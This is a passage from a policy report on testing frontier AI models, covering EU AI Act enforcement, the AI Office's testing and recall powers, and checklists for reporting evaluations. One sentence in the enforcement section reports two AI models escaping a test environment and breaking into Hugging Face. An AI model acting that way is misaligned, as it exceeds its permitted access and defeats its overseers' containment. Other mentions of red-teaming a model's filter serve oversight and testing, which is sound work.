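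The new transcripts would show the refusals but not the model's true ability. For 83 successes in 90 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the tier's threshold. The AI Office could then run its own tests of the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this to judge compliance when the company's information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.

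*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that the European Commission can demand, including the model's weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging to keep the tests confidential. In this case, the AI Office could run the refused tasks on a version without refusals, add new tasks, and try to get past the filter on the public version.

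If these tests raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission could request better safeguards under Article 93(1)(b). It could also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93(1)(c). The company might instead offer to let only vetted security firms use the model to write exploits, and the Commission could make that promise binding under Article 93(3).

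A score above 90 by itself wouldn't justify a restriction, because the gateway test covers only one step of an attack. The AI Office would also need to know how many exposed gateways European water companies have, and whether the filter stops people who try hard to get past it.

In an emergency, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. This power would be most useful for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. But the AI Office would have to learn of the danger before the release, and the Model Report may not arrive until release day or later.

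### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, didn't delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a different category, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Commission's current text shows no changes to Articles 91 to 93.

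The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before August and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

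In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman responded to a journalist's question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents by saying that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. This public warning doesn't show that the AI Office had tested either company's models.

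The AI Office may not have enough staff to test many models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. If ten companies each update one report every six months, the unit will receive 20 updates a year, plus reports on new models.

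The Commission can use outside experts for some of the testing. The implementing regulation lets it choose them through an open call, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or award contracts through public procurement. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but many of the most experienced evaluators also work for AI companies, so the Commission may have to choose between an evaluator with recent experience of frontier models and one with no commercial ties.

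### Objections to the Code

The most basic objection is that developers judge their own risk. They decide whether it is acceptable, choose the outside evaluators and have a commercial reason to go ahead. Defenders can reply that developers know their models best, and that the Code makes them provide evidence that others can check. But this arrangement works only if the AI Office does check. With a small staff, it would do best to retest a few important results each year without telling companies in advance which ones, so that they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

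Developers also set their own thresholds, so "below the tier" can mean different things in different reports. If a competitor placed its cyber tier at 80, a score of 83 would trigger stronger safeguards there but not at the company in the example. The best argument for letting developers set thresholds is that those written into law would soon be out of date, as METR's trouble with saturated tests suggests. Companies also have to justify their tiers and record every change to the framework, so the AI Office can see if a tier moved just after a worrying score. The office receives all signatories' frameworks and could publish the range of their tiers without naming companies.

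Confidentiality makes both problems harder for outsiders to detect. As with the American tests, the reasons for secrecy don't rule out publishing a sentence with the score, the number of tasks and the main limitations. The Code does give the public another source of evidence, because signatories must offer some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

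Two American states rely more on publication than the EU does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires a public framework. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Unlike Article 92, neither law lets officials demand access to a model and test it. The required frameworks overlap enough for one document to serve more than one law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mostly follows the EU Code and also draws on SB 53.

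## Checklists for reporting an evaluation

The EU's Code specifies what its signatories must include in a Model Report. Other evaluators mostly decide for themselves what to disclose, and since 2025 governments and researchers have written several guides to help them. The guides largely agree on what a good report contains, but differ in their intended readers and the kinds of test they cover.

### Who the guides are for

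NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. There seems to be no final version yet, and an international guide that builds on NIST's still linked to the draft in July.

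That guide is *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It wrote the guide for third-party evaluators that run existing automated tests of what a model can do. The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, trials with people or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. An evaluator could follow it to run a set of virology questions, but would need other guidance for a cyber range, a jailbreak test or a laboratory trial. In November, NIST published a separate draft on trials with people.

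Members of the Network also wrote posts on single questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI Safety Institute, covers disclosure and appeared on the website of the Canadian industry ministry (ISED). *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, is about testing complete applications. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and a general benchmark wouldn't reveal that.

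France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This summary of its advice comes from UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). ISED mentions a post by the safety unit of the EU's AI Office on the risks a test addresses, but UK AISI's July list of the posts doesn't include it.

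Researchers have written more detailed checklists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for describing the circumstances of a test, such as who chose and paid the evaluators. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool from the EvalEval Coalition research group that collects published benchmark results and flags missing information.

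| Guide | Intended users | Tests covered | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 (draft) | Technical staff | Automated benchmarks | Practices for choosing, running and reporting tests |
| The Network's guide | Third-party evaluators | Existing automated tests of capability | Step-by-step advice, up to debugging |
| Canada's post (ISED) | All evaluators | Any | Five minimum items and advice on what to withhold |
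| INESIA's post | Evaluators short of time or money | Any | Advice on priorities |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute's post | Evaluators of deployed applications | Whole AI systems | Process from choosing risks to analysing failures |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Developers and outside reviewers | Chemical and biological benchmarks | 28 graded criteria, sample answers and a three-page template |
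| Audit Cards (Staufer and colleagues) | Evaluators and their readers | Any | Three principles, six features and a checklist |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Researchers and policymakers | Published benchmark results | Records that software fills in, with a plain-language view |

STREAM is the most specific checklist. Each criterion has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a full standard, worth one. For example, a report earns half a point if it states whether a score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous skill. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and state whether the evaluators set them before the test. In the sample answer, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has them.

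All the information has to be in the report itself. A developer that leaves out the human baseline gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's original paper includes one.

### A combined checklist

The following list merges the guides' main items and gives an error that each one helps to prevent.

| Item | What the report should state | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The risk or question behind the test | An official uses a test of office work to judge misuse |
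| Decision and audience | Who will use the result, and which results would change their next step | Evaluators spend weeks on a number that nobody can act on |
| Construct measured | An exact definition of the skill and what the test leaves out | "Writes exploits" becomes "can break into water companies" |
| Dataset origin | Who wrote the tasks and when, how many there are, whether they are public, and one example | Memorised answers look like skill |
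| Model version and settings | The exact version, its active safeguards, and the tools and budget it had | Readers apply a result for the filtered model to one without filters |
| Elicitation | Prompts, scaffolds, number of attempts, and changes made along the way | A poor set-up makes a capable model look weak |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, how much time and help they had, and how they scored | "Better than experts" turns out to mean better than students |
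| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, the number of runs, and which kind of accuracy it describes | A difference due to chance becomes a ranking |
| Limits | Where the result may not apply, what would disprove the conclusion, and when to repeat the test | Officials rely on a result after the model has changed |
| Conflicts of interest | Who chose and paid the evaluator, and other ties to the developer | A developer's paid test looks independent |
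| Access | The evaluator's time, computing power and level of access to the model | A two-day test looks like a thorough search |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | A mistake goes uncorrected |

No guide covers every item equally well. STREAM has no criterion on who paid for a test, while Audit Cards leave much of the technical detail to other guides. INESIA most clearly advises starting from a decision.

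Some of the items also conflict. Identical settings can make a comparison unfair if the prompt suits one model better than another. The Network recommends always grading answers by the same rules, but letting prompts differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators should then record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

The list doesn't include a pass mark, because the right one depends on the use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests setting one by naming failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, or by comparing the system with an earlier version, a person or a similar product. An agency that processes benefit claims might reject any system that leaks applicants' data, and require any other system to make no more errors than the agency's staff.

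### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two kinds of accuracy introduced in the first section. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is accuracy on similar questions. A small example shows why generalized accuracy is more uncertain.

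In the water-company example, suppose the model attempts each of the 100 gateway tasks ten times. It solves 80 tasks every time and 14 never, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the other six. Its score is 83%. If the evaluator repeats the test with the same 100 tasks, only those six can change the result. The standard error of the benchmark accuracy is therefore

√(6 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) / 100 = 0.4 percentage points,

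which gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 84%.

With 100 new tasks, the model could by chance meet 10 that it can never solve, or 20. The standard error for generalized accuracy therefore depends on how much the model's success rate differs from task to task. The standard deviation of those rates is about 36 percentage points, so the standard error is

36 / √100 = 3.6 percentage points,

and the interval is about 76% to 90%. If the evaluator ran every task 1,000 times, the first interval would almost disappear, but the second would hardly change.

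ISED recommends reporting an interval for almost every evaluation and describes performance on similar questions as the more meaningful measure. A report that gives the narrow interval without saying which kind of accuracy it covers could make an official far too confident about performance on flaws that weren't in the test.

Evaluators can make the second interval somewhat narrower without writing more tasks. Keller and colleagues used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that, like item response theory, can estimate question difficulty and model ability. In tests on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, its intervals were narrower than those from simpler methods, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

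Reporting how much results vary across repeated attempts at the same question can help distinguish models that fail in different ways. In one example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their results on the same table problem were fairly consistent, while their results on the same argument varied more between attempts. If a hacking test showed the second pattern, an attacker would gain more by retrying, which the average alone wouldn't reveal.

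### What to withhold, and from whom

Evaluators can't safely publish everything on the checklist. ISED recommends openness by default but makes exceptions for dangerous content, methods of defeating safeguards, and test questions that developers could use for training. It proposes layered disclosure, in which the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer each get a different level of detail.

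For the gateway test, the public would get the score, the settings, the limitations and an account of how the evaluators built and checked the tasks, perhaps with an invented sample task. A trusted government institute could also see the real tasks and transcripts, so it could check the result and work out which gateways most need patching. The developer would get the prompts that defeated its filter, so it could fix the filter. It wouldn't need all the test tasks, and it could train its next model on them.

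An evaluator can help detect contamination by publishing some questions, withholding the rest, and comparing a model's scores on the two sets, but only if the withheld set is large enough. Suppose a model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally difficult withheld ones. If the evaluator withheld 20 of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about 20 ± 21 points, so chance could explain the difference. If the evaluator withheld 50, the interval is about 20 ± 15 points, which is good evidence of contamination.

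ISED gives another reason to withhold a large share of the test questions. Developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, so withholding only a few offers little protection. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

Keeping tests secret prevents outsiders from checking them. A secret task may be broken or easy to cheat on, as some were in CAISI's non-public version of CVE-Bench. Outsiders who saw only the scores could not have found those loopholes.

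Developers can partly make up for withholding sensitive details. Under STREAM, they lose no points for withholding them if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement for the report. They can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues show how to do this for a question about modifying a pathogen, and state how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test.

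A public body can also run the tests itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme will grade models on data that only NIST holds. Participation is voluntary, and the first phase accepts only a limited number of models and tasks. NIST warned against overinterpreting the early results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

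All these remedies rely on checks by a few selected organisations instead of checks that anyone could make. This is enough to catch many mistakes, but it will not persuade readers who distrust those organisations. A foreign developer, for example, may doubt an American test even if an American agency has confirmed the details.

### What published reports leave out

Three studies have measured how much evaluators report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two accompany Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards.

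| Study | Material | Scoring | Overall result | Most often missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | 3 developers' reports from spring 2025 | Each criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied | At least one report fully met 8 of 23 criteria; the best effort on another 8 was partial; none met the other 7 | Sample questions, full elicitation details, results that would disprove the conclusions |
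| Staufer and colleagues | 20 reports by developers and third parties, 2023–2025 | 0 to 2 on nine components | Average 0.86 | How evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15), access and resources (0.35) |
| Reuel and colleagues | About 102,000 published results for 5,816 models | Software checks which fields contain information | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting | Token limits and temperature (a setting for randomness); for agents, plans and limits |

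Each study used a different scale, so the figures aren't comparable. But all three found that evaluators often leave out information readers need to interpret a score.

Reed and colleagues show how a test's answer format can change a conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer. When SecureBio asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended this harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so a checklist alone would not have prevented the mistake.

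Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not that it had scored above experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three, although one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test.

Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most evaluations independently and by inviting the companies to object. The reports predate STREAM, so the study can't show whether the standard has improved reporting.

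Government institutes also omitted information from their reports. Staufer and colleagues gave above-average scores of about 1.2 to two joint reports by the British and American institutes, on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both scored zero for reporting how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Part of the reason may be that only 8 of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies the study reviewed covered reporting of this item. Only 2 covered access and resources.

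The largest study, by Reuel and colleagues, has the weakest connection to risk, because most of the results it collected from leaderboards and other public sources were not from tests of dangerous capabilities. They found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. That figure is low partly because the database that supplies much of this information had matching records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

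Their comparison of developers with outside evaluators is more informative. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported on, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside evaluators supplied 16.6%. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 had results that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error, but readers can't tell without the settings.

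### Complete reports and useful ones

A complete checklist makes a report easier to check but doesn't make the evaluation good. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is "highly flawed", as long as it gives reviewers enough information to find the flaws. If most intruders use stolen passwords, the gateway evaluation tests the wrong step, even if its report includes all 12 items. Someone who investigates such break-ins might notice this from the stated purpose, but an adviser with only a few minutes probably wouldn't. The checklist therefore helps the adviser mainly if a specialist has checked the report first.

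There is little evidence from officials themselves about how they use evaluation reports. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and concluded that auditors use these reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers have limited time and technical knowledge. They cite two interviewees for this, a policy researcher and someone who supports evaluations and standards, so the evidence may be second-hand.

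Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people in technical, engineering and policy roles. All the policy participants said that policymakers need clear takeaways, so the tool's summary view replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One participant said it was "huge" how much time the tool saved. Praise given to a tool's developers in an interview is weak evidence that the tool improves decisions, and its usability has not yet been tested systematically.

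The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* lists statements that officials can responsibly make, such as the share of a model's results that comes from independent evaluators, and warns them not to call a model "the safest" on the basis of the tool. It also allows them to say that the collection contains no safety evaluations of a model. Such evaluations may still exist, because the collection would not include classified American tests or results that UK AISI shares only within government.

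Checklists also take time to complete. Staufer and colleagues warn that this may be hard for small organisations and for urgent evaluations, but McCaslin and colleagues say a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria. An institute with a week to test a model might reasonably complete the items on settings, uncertainty and limits first and add the rest later.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these checklists help officials reach better conclusions. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read either a complete report or a short summary of the same evaluation, then count how many in each group drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support, such as that the model could break into water companies.
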